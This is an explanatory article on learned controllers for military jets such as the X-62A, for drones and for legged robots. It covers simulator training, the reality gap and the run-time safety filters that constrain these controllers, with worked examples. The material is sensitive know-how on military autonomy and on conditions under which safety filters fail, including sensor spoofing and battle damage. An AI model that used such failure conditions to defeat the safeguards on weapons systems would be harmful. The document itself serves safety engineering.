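# Learned control of military aircraft, drones and legged robots, and how its safety can be shown

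## What a learned controller does, and how it differs from software-only AI

A learned controller is a computer program, usually a neural network, that turns measurements of a machine's position and motion into movement commands many times a second. Engineers train the program, mostly by trial and error in a physics simulator, rather than writing its rules by hand. They then load it onto an aircraft, a drone or a walking robot. Researchers also call a learned controller a policy.

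Automatic flight is much older than learned control. The Sperry Corporation built the first aircraft autopilot in 1912 (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*), and conventional autopilots still follow rules that an engineer can read. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reported that all autonomous flight software then in deployment was deterministic and rule-based, and attributed this to a general lack of trust in AI. Learned controllers are attractive for tasks where good rules are hard to write, such as dogfighting, chasing a drone that dodges, or crossing rubble on four legs. In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It is difficult to show that such a controller is safe, because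 a trained network contains no readable rules and an enemy will be trying to make it fail.

### The control loop

Motion control is a loop. On a four-legged robot, an inertial sensor measures rotation and acceleration, and encoders measure the angle of each joint. These readings are noisy, so a program called a state estimator combines them into an estimate of the robot's position, speed and orientation. The policy takes this state estimate, together with an instruction such as "forward at one metre per second", and computes a command. A fast conventional layer beneath it, the inner loop, converts the command into motor torques. The motors move the body, the sensors measure the result, and the loop repeats. A single state estimate leaves out a lot, such as how slippery the ground is, so designers almost always give the policy a short history of recent measurements as well, according to *Learning-based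 legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

The policy itself does little computation. Its weights are normally fixed by the time it reaches the machine, and each decision takes one pass through the network. That network can be far smaller than a chatbot's. The one in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which moves a Unitree Go1 robot dog, has three layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons. During training, a policy often picks commands partly at random to explore, but engineers usually remove this randomness on hardware. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues flew their networks on small quadrotors and always used the average of the output distribution, so the same observation produced the same command.

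Because control is a loop, an error at one stage affects all the others, and the cause of a failure can be hard to find. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this problem in a small interceptor aircraft. Early flights went badly, and it was unclear whether the policy or the perception system that located the target was at fault. Later flights replaced the real target with a virtual one whose position the software knew exactly. The policy intercepted the virtual target, which showed that the controller was not at fault, but these flights did not test the whole loop.

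### Reward, and two kinds of limit

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The program in training, called the agent, issues a command, the simulator computes what the machine does next, and a formula written by the engineers returns a number called the reward. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how the algorithm adjusts the network's weights over thousands to millions of these interactions to raise the total reward. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …], the expected sum of the rewards at successive time steps.

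Most projects also discount later rewards, which affects safety. The Go1 policy makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, and its designers multiplied the weight of a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. A reward one second ahead therefore counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead for about 8 per cent. This is reasonable for a robot dog, whose mistakes have quick consequences, but an aircraft can make a crash unavoidable much more than five seconds before it happens.

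What a controller learns depends on what the reward formula contains. Dunlap and colleagues used quadrotors to imitate a spacecraft inspecting another spacecraft, and their reward was 0.1 times the number of points inspected minus 0.1 times a measure of fuel use. The formula had no term for collisions, which a separate layer of written code handled. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat contest run by DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the simulator gave reward only for damage, and an agent did damage only while its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone ahead of its own nose. An untrained agent might never reach that position, and so never get any reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added intermediate rewards based on what experts know about air combat, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping speeds up learning, but it also builds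 the engineers' opinions about good flying into the controller.

Engineers can also put safety into this formula as a penalty. Such a limit is called a soft constraint, because training discourages the agent from breaking it but nothing prevents the finished policy from doing so. Hobbs and colleagues drew up several for a planned test in which a network flies a wingman into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. For example, within 500 feet, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail, and the wingman should keep out of the leader's jet wash. Passing quickly through jet wash may do no harm, but loitering in it wears the aircraft and can lead to loss of control, so a graded penalty suits the problem. The "hard deck" of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, was also a soft constraint. An aircraft that went below it lost the fight, but no code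 prevented it from descending that far.

A hard constraint is a limit that written code enforces while the machine is running, whatever command the policy produces. The simplest form is a clamp. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clamp that limited g-forces on the X-62A by keeping commands between 0.2 g and 4 g. The commands stayed within that range, but the measured forces overshot it by fractions of a g because the clamp acts on the command and the aircraft responds with a lag. More elaborate hard constraints belong to run time assurance, in which a monitor changes or replaces unsafe commands during operation.

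### From the simulator to the machine

Training happens in simulation because it takes an enormous number of trials. Ha and colleagues report that the simulator Isaac Sim can generate nearly a million state transitions per second. If each transition stands for a 0.02-second step, one second of computing yields more than five hours of robot experience. A real robot could not gather experience that fast, and it would lose some of its time to falls.

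Differences between the simulator and the real machine, known as the reality gap, make a policy trained in simulation behave differently on hardware. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) treats this as a central problem of the field. Ha and colleagues give some of the causes: motors respond differently to the same command as they heat up, messages between components arrive late by varying amounts, and robot feet are soft, while most simulators assume rigid bodies. A policy can also come to rely on something that exists only in the simulator. For example, one commonly used simulated humanoid, when rewarded only for moving forward, tends to end up gliding along with its joints oscillating at a frequency too high for any real motor to reproduce.

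Some of the differences come from how the engineers set up the task. In the interceptor project, each training episode ended when the aircraft reached its target, so the policy had no training for what came next. In real flight, the aircraft flew through the virtual target and kept going. In three of six engagements with a stationary target, it then made an aggressive manoeuvre to get the target back in view. An aircraft that has just reached its target may be low, fast and close to something solid.

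The standard remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers train the policy in thousands of slightly inaccurate simulators rather than one carefully tuned one, varying masses, friction, motor strength and delays from one episode to the next. Ha and colleagues reason that if a policy copes with a wide enough range of simulated worlds, the real one will "hopefully" fall within that range. It often does, and Dunlap and colleagues, among many others, have moved policies to hardware with no further training. But the range covers only the variation that the engineers thought to include, and an opponent has good reason to look for conditions outside it.

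### Where the policy sits in an F-16

An F-16 is hard to fly without a computer because its designers gave up natural stability for agility. The bare airframe does not return to steady flight after a disturbance, so a flight control system makes constant corrections. According to Search, the pilot sends a "request" to that system rather than flying the aircraft directly. A learned controller takes the pilot's place and sends its requests to the same system. In DARPA's flight programme on the X-62A, the agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle.

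Singletary and colleagues describe how such a request reaches the aircraft's control surfaces. Their software, which supervised a human pilot, produced a load factor (how many g the aircraft should pull) and a roll rate. An interface module converted the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers then calculated how far to deflect the elevator, ailerons and rudder. A neural network can issue much the same commands. In a simulation described in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), a network flying a model of the X-62 commanded the power lever, roll rate and load factor.

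*A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) removes the inner loop in simulation and trains one network to output aileron, elevator and rudder deflections directly, arguing that existing flight controllers restrict how freely a combat program can manoeuvre. Search, citing earlier work, considers direct control of the surfaces unlikely to succeed on a high-performance aircraft. A simulation does not settle the disagreement, because simulators are least accurate in the conditions where the network's task is hardest. Removing the inner loop also takes away a layer that safety engineers can analyse with conventional methods, and leaves the aircraft's basic stability to a network that nobody can interpret.

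The effect of a policy's commands also depends on the inner loop that carries them out. In an archived experiment in *BVR Sim* (2026), an open air-combat simulator, a policy trained only on the F-16 flew four other fighters without retraining. It won 45.50 per cent of its simulated fights on average when each aircraft had an inner loop tuned to it, but 13.21 per cent when the F-16's settings were left in place. Only aggregate results survive, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the difference is large. A safety claim therefore covers one policy with one inner loop on one airframe, and needs to be reassessed if any of them changes.

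### Four legs and four rotors

On a quadruped the policy usually outputs a target angle for every joint, about 50 times a second. A simple controller then computes the torque, about 1,000 times a second, by a rule that fits on one line:

torque = P × (target angle − measured angle) − D × joint speed

P and D are fixed numbers that the engineers choose. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper. *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) explains that the simple rule handles small errors while the network handles the pattern of steps. According to Ha and colleagues, the joint never reaches the target angle. The policy moves the target to produce useful forces, as one might steer a weight by pulling on a spring. A safety reviewer would therefore learn rather little from checking whether the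 targets are plausible leg positions.

An exception is *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which removed the spring rule and had the network output torques directly. The robot crossed varied terrain and withstood large disturbances better than a version with joint targets. However, a policy that sets torques has to run far more often, at about 1,000 decisions a second.

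Small drones follow the same pattern as aircraft. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned pursuit policy sent commands 100 times a second to a quadcopter's off-the-shelf flight controller, which controlled the rotors. The quadcopter flew indoors against a simulated evader, in an arena of 8 by 8 by 5 metres where a motion capture system supplied accurate position and orientation 200 times a second. A drone in the field has to estimate its own position, and usually the target's, with much less accurate instruments.

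### What separates this from AI that outputs text or code

A learned controller must produce each command on time, because a late command was computed for a state that the machine has since left. A policy that runs 50 times per second has 20 milliseconds to produce each command, whereas a language model's answer is just as good if it arrives two seconds late. A person or another program can also usually check text and code before they take effect, although an AI agent with access to live computer systems can do irreversible damage too. A learned controller's output moves the machine directly, and there is no time to review it during a gust or a stumble.

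Physical machines also have momentum. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that is exactly at the minimum permitted distance from its leader but closing too fast for any command to prevent a collision. The wingman has not yet broken any rule. A safety check must therefore establish that some available sequence of commands would keep the machine within its limits from now on, because being within them at this instant is not enough.

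Stopping is often a reasonable default for software that misbehaves, but not for many of these machines. A legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls. A quadrotor can brake to a hover, and Singletary and colleagues report one that did so from over 100 kilometres an hour without crossing a virtual fence. A jet has to keep flying, so the recovery manoeuvre that Singletary and colleagues chose for the X-62A was a level 180-degree turn. The radius of such a turn is V² / (g tan φ) for speed V and bank angle φ. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, and the turn takes some 37 seconds, puts a steady 2 g on the pilot and needs several kilometres of clear air.

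Real-world data is scarce for the same reasons. Search puts the cost of flight time for the X-62A work at millions of dollars, and Hobbs and colleagues call the test aircraft one-of-a-kind national assets. They also cite an estimate that traditional testing of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours. Robots are cheaper, but they fall, and Ha and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to return a fallen robot to a known starting position for the next trial. Every trial also wears the hardware, so the machine changes slightly over a test campaign.

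The last difference matters most for military use. People attack language models with text, but they can attack a learned controller by changing the physical world its sensors measure, without touching its software. Search lists what a contested environment does to a fighter's sensors: warning receivers report threats that are not there, infrared cameras lose a target against the sky, and without GPS the aircraft falls back on inertial navigation, which can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or worse. The X-62A flights involved none of this. Search points out that the agent received the other aircraft's data directly instead of having to sense it, and that the opponent was cooperative.

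### How long a human has to intervene

The dogfights of 2023 show how little time a human can have to intervene. In nose-to-nose passes, the two aircraft came as close as "2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour", according to the Air Force release *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The release does not specify whose speed that is. If it is the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks, each aircraft was flying at about 600 miles per hour. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, the aircraft would cover the 2,000 feet between them in 1.14 seconds. A learned controller making 50 decisions a second, the rate in the AlphaDogfight simulator, would issue about 57 commands in that time.

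The release gives no decision rate for the X-62A, so 57 commands is an illustration. Even at ten decisions a second, there would be 11 commands in just over a second, and if each aircraft was doing 1,200 miles per hour head-on, the time would halve. The aircraft also needs some of that time to roll and build up g after a command arrives. Nobody can read, judge and approve commands at that pace. Each safety pilot aboard the X-62A could instead switch the AI off. That works if the pilot sees trouble early enough to fly out of it, but when the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart there is time for perhaps one reaction. Protection in the final second has to come from limits that people set before the flight and a computer enforces.

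### Motion, missions and targets

A learned controller does not have to decide where to go or whom to attack. Search distinguishes agents that work the stick, rudder and throttle from agents that make high-level choices, such as which target to attack first, and a military system could use either kind without the other. Public debate about autonomous weapons mostly concerns the choice of targets. Safe movement is a separate issue, because an aircraft with a lawful target and full human authorisation can still collide with its wingman. The two issues overlap when the target affects how the aircraft moves. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, for example, the reward for keeping an opponent in front of the nose determined how the agent flew.

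Vision-language-action models fall between these levels. They are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the red box", and output actions for a robot. Many run too slowly to keep a robot balanced or an aircraft stable, so a faster, lower-level controller does that.

Almost all the evidence on learned motion control of full-size jets comes from one aircraft, the X-62A. In 2025, Search could identify no other aircraft that had flown live air combat of this kind under AI control. Some of the X-62A's best-documented safety flights had a human pilot at the controls, so they tested the protective layer without a neural network flying the aircraft. Small drones and four-legged robots have a far larger experimental record, mostly from laboratories and without enemy fire.

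## Proofs about the hard-coded safety layer

Engineers rarely try to prove that a learned controller is safe by itself. They usually put a small conventional program between the controller and the machine, and prove that this program keeps the machine within its limits whatever the controller commands. This method is called run time assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe it as the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real autonomous systems. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine, so their value depends on how closely the model matches the real machine.

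### The argument for a separate safety layer

The argument runs as follows:

1. A learned policy performs the task better than a hand-written controller.
2. Nobody can fully check how the policy will behave.
3. Engineers can fully check a small monitor and a simple backup controller.
4. Safety should therefore rest on the monitor and the backup, and the policy only has to perform the task.

The claim about performance holds for some tasks and not others. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite the AlphaDogfight Trials as a case where reinforcement learning outperformed people. In their own planned flight test, however, a network is to rejoin a formation, a task for which an earlier Test Pilot School project, Have Raider, used traditional control theory. Where a conventional controller works well enough, this argument is not a reason to replace it with a network.

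The claim that nobody can fully check the policy is much harder to dispute. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, and the testing would have to start again if the network were retrained. Mathematical analysis can prove some facts about a network, but Hobbs and colleagues consider these systems often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

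Whether engineers can fully check the monitor and the backup depends on the machine. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a six-rotor drone whose backup cut the thrust and released a parachute. They assume that predicting whether an aircraft will stay safe for a short time is far simpler than flying it along a route, which is plausible for a drone with a parachute. A jet's backup is much harder to verify because it has to keep flying the aircraft from any speed and attitude the policy might leave it in.

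The monitor can also become too large to check easily. Lazarus and colleagues trained their monitor by reinforcement learning but restricted it to a weighted sum of chosen features, because a neural network would be too hard to verify. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues instead trained neural networks to decide when the backup should take over, in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Those networks had from about 530,000 to 2.1 million parameters. They did well in simulation, but run time assurance is meant to keep safety from depending on a network that is hard to verify.

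The conclusion also relies on an unstated assumption that the written limits cover everything that could go wrong. A filter that enforces a minimum altitude, for example, does not keep a wingman out of its leader's jet wash. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues accept this point, and expect run time assurance to add to confidence in the primary controller rather than replace it. The arrangement still has a practical advantage, because the proof makes no reference to the policy's internals and so holds even after engineers retrain or replace the policy.

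An alternative to the hard-coded layer is a soft constraint with a very large penalty, and Miller and colleagues worked out how large the penalty has to be. If each time step earns at most r, each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, and an episode lasts at most n steps, then a penalty of r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)) outweighs anything the policy could gain by breaking the limit. With their values (r = 1, γ = 0.995 and n = 400), the penalty is about 1,485, while the most a policy could earn is 200. The best possible policy under that penalty never breaks the limit, provided that some policy can obey it.

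Training does not always find the best possible policy, though, and the result applies only to the simulated machine. If events are partly random, the penalty formula also divides by the probability of the least likely sequence. At one chance in ten per step for 400 steps, the penalty would exceed 10⁴⁰⁰, too large for a standard floating-point number. A hard constraint avoids this problem because it acts on the command, whatever the policy has learned.

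### Simplex, and when to switch

The oldest version of the design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. An advanced controller, which needs no certificate, runs the machine in normal conditions. Engineers certify in advance a less capable baseline controller and a decision module that switches to it when necessary. A learned policy suits the role of advanced controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module also returns control to the learned policy once the machine is safe and stable again.

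The hard part is knowing when to switch to the backup. Miller and colleagues use a three-state example to show that a natural rule, simulating the policy a few seconds ahead and switching if it is about to break a limit, is unsafe. The policy first moves the machine from the starting state to a second state that breaks no limit, so the rule allows the move. From the second state, both the policy and the backup lead to a violation, so switching is useless. Looking further ahead does not solve the problem, because one can always construct an example with a longer path between the mistake and the violation.

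The correct rule depends on what the backup controller can do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the backup controller keeps the machine recoverable for ever. The decision module allows a command only if the next state will also be recoverable. The proof is by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and both allowed commands and the backup controller keep it in one. Because the computer checks only at intervals, engineers shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the machine could move between checks. For a jet descending at 125 metres per second, with 50 checks a second, that margin is 2.5 metres.

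Miller and colleagues compared these rules in simulations where a follower, in some cases an aircraft, tracked a leader and had to avoid hitting it. Methods that looked ahead for broken limits sometimes allowed violations, as the theory predicts. The researchers used the faulty rule in most scenarios because the recoverable set was too hard to compute exactly for anything but a simple car-following problem. With their learned monitor, the follower broke no limits in any test run, including some from starting positions not used in training. These runs do not prove that the monitor is safe from every starting position.

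In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks during operation instead of proving the baseline controller safe beforehand. In their case study, neural networks flying groups of simulated F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, and the architecture provably prevented collisions. Miller and colleagues regard this guarantee as conditional, because it holds only if the backup can recover from every state that passes the checks.

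Simplex is a switching design that runs a planned safety manoeuvre and then gives control back to the policy. A latched design also replaces the policy, but keeps the backup in control until a stated condition holds. The parachute used by Lazarus and colleagues is an extreme case, since the drone never resumes its flight. A filtering design leaves the policy in control and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. For a jet in formation or a robot on a narrow path, a small correction may let the task continue, whereas a full recovery manoeuvre would end it.

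### The safe set and its boundary

Proofs about a safety filter use two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no limit. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which available commands can keep the machine within its limits forever. The wingman that is closing too fast on its leader is in the constraint set but outside the safe set. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give a simpler example of such a state, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall.

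The car's safe set is easy to write down. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the strongest available braking, the car needs v²/(2a) of road to stop. Define

h = 2ad − v²

The car can stop in time exactly when h is zero or more. It can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary, where h = 0, so it stays safe if h does not fall at that boundary. Nagumo's theorem makes this precise: for a suitably smooth h, a controller can keep the machine in the set for ever if and only if, at every point of the boundary, some available command makes the rate of change of h zero or positive. For the car, that rate is

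dh/dt = −2v(a + u)

where u is the acceleration towards the wall, between −a and a. At the boundary, only u = −a, full braking, keeps h from falling. The theorem is useful because it replaces a search through every possible future with a test at individual states, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*.

### From the boundary condition to a filter

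Taken literally, the boundary condition would let the policy accelerate until the last instant and then require full braking. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α that the engineers choose. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it, so h can never drop faster than a decaying exponential, which approaches zero without reaching it. A small α makes the filter act early and gently, and a large α makes it act late and hard.

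For many machines, including the aircraft models in this section, the command u enters the equations of motion in a simple way: dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, in which ∇h is the list of slopes of h with respect to each part of the state. The safety condition is therefore linear in the command. If one pictures all possible commands as points in space, a flat plane separates the safe ones from the unsafe ones. The filter solves this problem at every step:

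minimise ‖u − u_desired‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0

If the policy's command is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter moves it to the nearest point on the boundary plane. Finding that point is a type of problem called a quadratic programme, and a computer can solve a small one in far less time than a control step.

This calculation does not account for the limits of the actuators, so every command on the safe side of the plane might demand more than the motors or control surfaces can deliver. Engineers could clamp the result, or relax the safety condition until an achievable command satisfies it, but Molnar and colleagues note that either step gives up the formal guarantee. In their simulations, they tuned the controllers to keep the commands within reasonable bounds.

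General-purpose solvers work by successive approximation and may not distinguish their own failure from a problem with no solution. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) addresses this for filters with one safety condition and simple limits on each command. It gives an exact test of whether a safe command exists, and a method that finds the safe command nearest to the policy's within a known number of steps. With two commands, such as roll rate and load factor, the method needs at most four steps. This bound matters because the filter, like the policy, has to deliver every command on time.

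### An altitude floor, worked through

A minimum altitude is a useful test case because the equations for a wings-level pull-out are simple enough to solve by hand. In the model that Singletary and colleagues used for the X-62A, a jet with airspeed V and dive angle γ loses height at a rate of V sin γ. If it pulls a load factor of n, the dive angle shrinks at a rate of (g/V)(n − cos γ). Dividing height loss by the rate of shallowing, and summing from the initial angle to level flight, gives the height that the pull-out uses:

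height lost = (V²/g) · ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 278 metres while levelling out with a 4 g pull, which takes a little over four seconds. If the pull takes half a second to take effect, the jet loses another 62 metres, for a total of about 340. At 300 metres above its altitude floor, the jet is still within its limits but can no longer avoid going below the floor.

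Altitude cannot be used directly as the barrier function because its rate of change, −V sin γ, does not contain the load factor. The filter's condition therefore could not determine how hard to pull. Molnar and colleagues compare several solutions, including high-order barrier functions, which combine a limit with its own rate of change. They found that the barrier function must be constructed carefully for the filter to make the aircraft accelerate, pitch and roll together to avoid danger.

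For the wings-level jet, the pull-out formula supplies a suitable barrier function directly. Leaving the half-second delay aside, let h be the height above the floor minus the height that a 4 g pull-out would use. A short calculation gives

dh/dt = −V sin γ · (4 − n) / (4 − cos γ)

In a dive, this is negative unless n = 4, so at the boundary the filter must command the full 4 g, just as the car must brake fully. Further from the boundary, it can command less. With α set at 0.5 per second, the filter starts to act when h falls to 250 metres, with the jet about 528 metres above the floor. If the policy holds the jet in its 30-degree dive until h is 100 metres, the filter requires at least 2.75 g. Because load factor is the only command, the quadratic programme picks the larger of the policy's value and the required minimum.

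### Backup sets and blended commands

Few machines have a safe set that fits in one formula. The backup-set method avoids the need for one by simulating the recovery. It starts with a small set of states that are plainly safe and that the backup controller can maintain indefinitely, such as a drone hovering or an aircraft circling at a safe height. At every step, the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state for T seconds. It then calculates

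h = min(lowest safety margin during the manoeuvre, margin inside the backup set at time T)

If h is zero or more, the machine can start its backup manoeuvre now, stay within its limits throughout, and end in a state where it can remain. Singletary and colleagues state the theorem that the states with h ≥ 0 form a valid safe set, and that the machine never leaves this set under the backup controller. This holds because a machine following a successful backup manoeuvre is, a moment later, further along the same manoeuvre, which ends in a set where the backup controller can keep it forever. For the diving jet, with a 4 g pull-up as its backup, the simulation gives the same h as the formula.

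The method also handles actuator limits. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that in some states in the constraint set, the actuators may be unable to deliver any command that satisfies an ordinary barrier condition. Inside the set built from the backup manoeuvre, the backup's own command is always available and is designed to stay within those limits.

A barrier filter built on this h still needs its slopes, and so has to calculate how a small change in the present state would alter the whole simulated manoeuvre. That is expensive for an aircraft model with many states. Singletary and colleagues therefore used a blended filter, which needs only the value of h:

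k = (1 − λ) · desired command + λ · backup command

λ = exp(−β · max(0, h))

The number β sets how quickly the filter takes over. When h is large, λ is close to zero and the desired command passes through almost unchanged. At the boundary, h = 0 and λ = 1, so the backup has full control. The second theorem follows because the machine cannot leave the safe set without reaching the boundary, and there the backup command keeps it inside. Suppose β is 0.01 per metre and the policy is holding the jet in its 30-degree dive. When h is 100 metres, λ is about 0.37, and the blend of 0.87 g from the policy and 4 g from the backup comes to about 2 g. A filter of this type supervised a human pilot aboard the X-62A.

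*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) derives a formula for a backup-based barrier filter that respects the actuators' limits. With this formula, the computer does not have to solve an optimisation problem at each step. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs. The first adjusts the command, the second accepts or rejects it, and the third switches to the backup at the latest suitable time.

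The same review identifies a weakness in the whole family. The filter usually tests whether the backup manoeuvre is feasible, not whether the policy would stay safe if it carried on. The filter will intervene if the backup's turn would be too wide, even when the policy is about to turn away from the boundary unaided. It will also let the policy head straight for danger as long as the backup still works.

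### Computing the largest possible safe set

Analysing a backup manoeuvre identifies only the states from which that manoeuvre works. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an older branch of control theory, identifies every state from which at least one sequence of commands would work. Wang and colleagues define a safety value for each state as the largest margin from failure that any sequence of commands can maintain. States with a value of zero or more form the largest safe set that the machine and its limits allow. The calculation also yields the best escape command in each state.

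This approach can include an opponent. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the calculation as a game in which the controller acts to avoid failure and a disturbance acts to cause it. A state counts as safe only if the controller can avoid failure under the worst disturbance. For a machine in combat, this is more relevant than a proof that assumes calm air and cooperative traffic. The proof still requires a stated limit on the disturbance's strength, and it does not cover an enemy who exceeds that limit.

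Standard solvers can only handle models with a few state variables, because they divide each variable into steps and store a value for every combination. With 100 steps per variable, the three-variable wings-level aircraft model needs a million values. Singletary and colleagues' full aircraft model has eight variables and would need 10¹⁶ values, or about 80 million gigabytes at eight bytes each. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes.

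Researchers are trying to overcome this limit in two ways. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) keeps the full grid but solves it in real time on the robot's onboard graphics processor. This removes much of the delay for small problems, although the grid still grows by the same factor with every added variable. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train a neural network to approximate the safety value. They report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also transferred a learned filter to a physical model car, which avoided collisions in real time. However, an approximation error near the boundary could lead the network to mark an unsafe state as safe, so the mathematical guarantee carries over only if someone separately proves a bound on that error.

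Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a method by the size of the problem and the available model. Grid-based reachability comes closest to the largest safe set for small systems with known equations. Control barrier functions require almost no computation when the equations have a convenient structure, and learned methods need less hand-tuning when the state has many dimensions. A full-size fighter does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it has too many states for a grid and a crash would be too serious for engineers to rely on an unproved approximation.

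### What the proofs assume

Every guarantee so far is conditional, and the altitude floor shows how much each condition matters. Suppose engineers design a filter for an immediate 4 g pull-out from a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, and it waits until the last possible moment to intervene. The table shows what happens if one condition is false, using figures calculated from the pull-out formula.

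| What differs from the design case | Height the pull-out needs | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 278 m | At the floor |
| The dive angle is 31 degrees | 296 m | 18 m below the floor |
| The airspeed is 275 m/s | 337 m | 58 m below |
| The pull takes effect half a second late | 340 m | 62 m below |
| The jet can pull only 3 g | 413 m | 135 m below |
| The jet pulls 4 g but stays banked at 60 degrees | 801 m | 523 m below |

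All the proofs assume that the model is right. Singletary and colleagues' model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind, and assumes the nose points in the direction of flight. It also holds the airspeed constant when calculating altitude, although a diving jet may speed up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that guarantees become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. They also note a smaller gap in the backup-set method, because a computer checks the simulated manoeuvre only at separate moments and so does not strictly rule out a violation between them. Engineers can allow for such errors by adding a safety margin if they know how large the errors can be.

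The filter also needs an accurate state estimate. A one-degree error in the dive angle reduces the altitude margin by 18 metres, and any error in altitude adds directly to that loss. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup-set guarantee to machines whose state estimates contain errors. Such a guarantee depends on a bound on the error, which is difficult to give when an enemy may be feeding the sensors false readings. The policy and the filter often share one state estimate, so the same bad reading can cause errors in both.

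Actuator authority, the force that the controls can produce, is the condition most exposed to battle damage. If damage leaves the jet with only 3 g, a filter that still calculates with 4 g starts the pull-out too late. The jet then passes through the floor in a 17-degree dive, sinking at about 72 metres per second, and levels off 135 metres below it. If the floor is 100 metres above the ground, the jet crashes. Because h stays positive until the pull-out begins, the filter's calculation gives no earlier sign of a problem. Engineers could design for 3 g, but the filter would then intervene 135 metres higher on every flight of an undamaged aircraft.

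A proof that relies on a backup manoeuvre requires the manoeuvre to always work and to end in a safe state. For the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues defined the end of the manoeuvre as a completed 180-degree turn. An aircraft that has turned away from a single straight boundary can fly on without crossing it. In a closed test range, the same aircraft would eventually reach the opposite side, and the filter would need another turn. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues suggest circling as a backup state for fixed-wing aircraft, which avoids this problem until fuel runs low. A predictable circle may be dangerous in combat, but it counts as safe in the proof because the constraints cover only altitude and boundaries.

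Finally, the limits must be compatible. A jet near both a boundary and its altitude floor may need to bank to avoid the boundary. At 60 degrees of bank, only half of its load factor acts to raise the nose, so 4 g raises it only as much as 2 g would with the wings level, and the pull-out needs 801 metres. Separate proofs for the floor and the boundary therefore do not show that the jet can respect both at once. The backup-set method can handle the combination if engineers take the smallest margin across all the limits and find one manoeuvre that respects them all.

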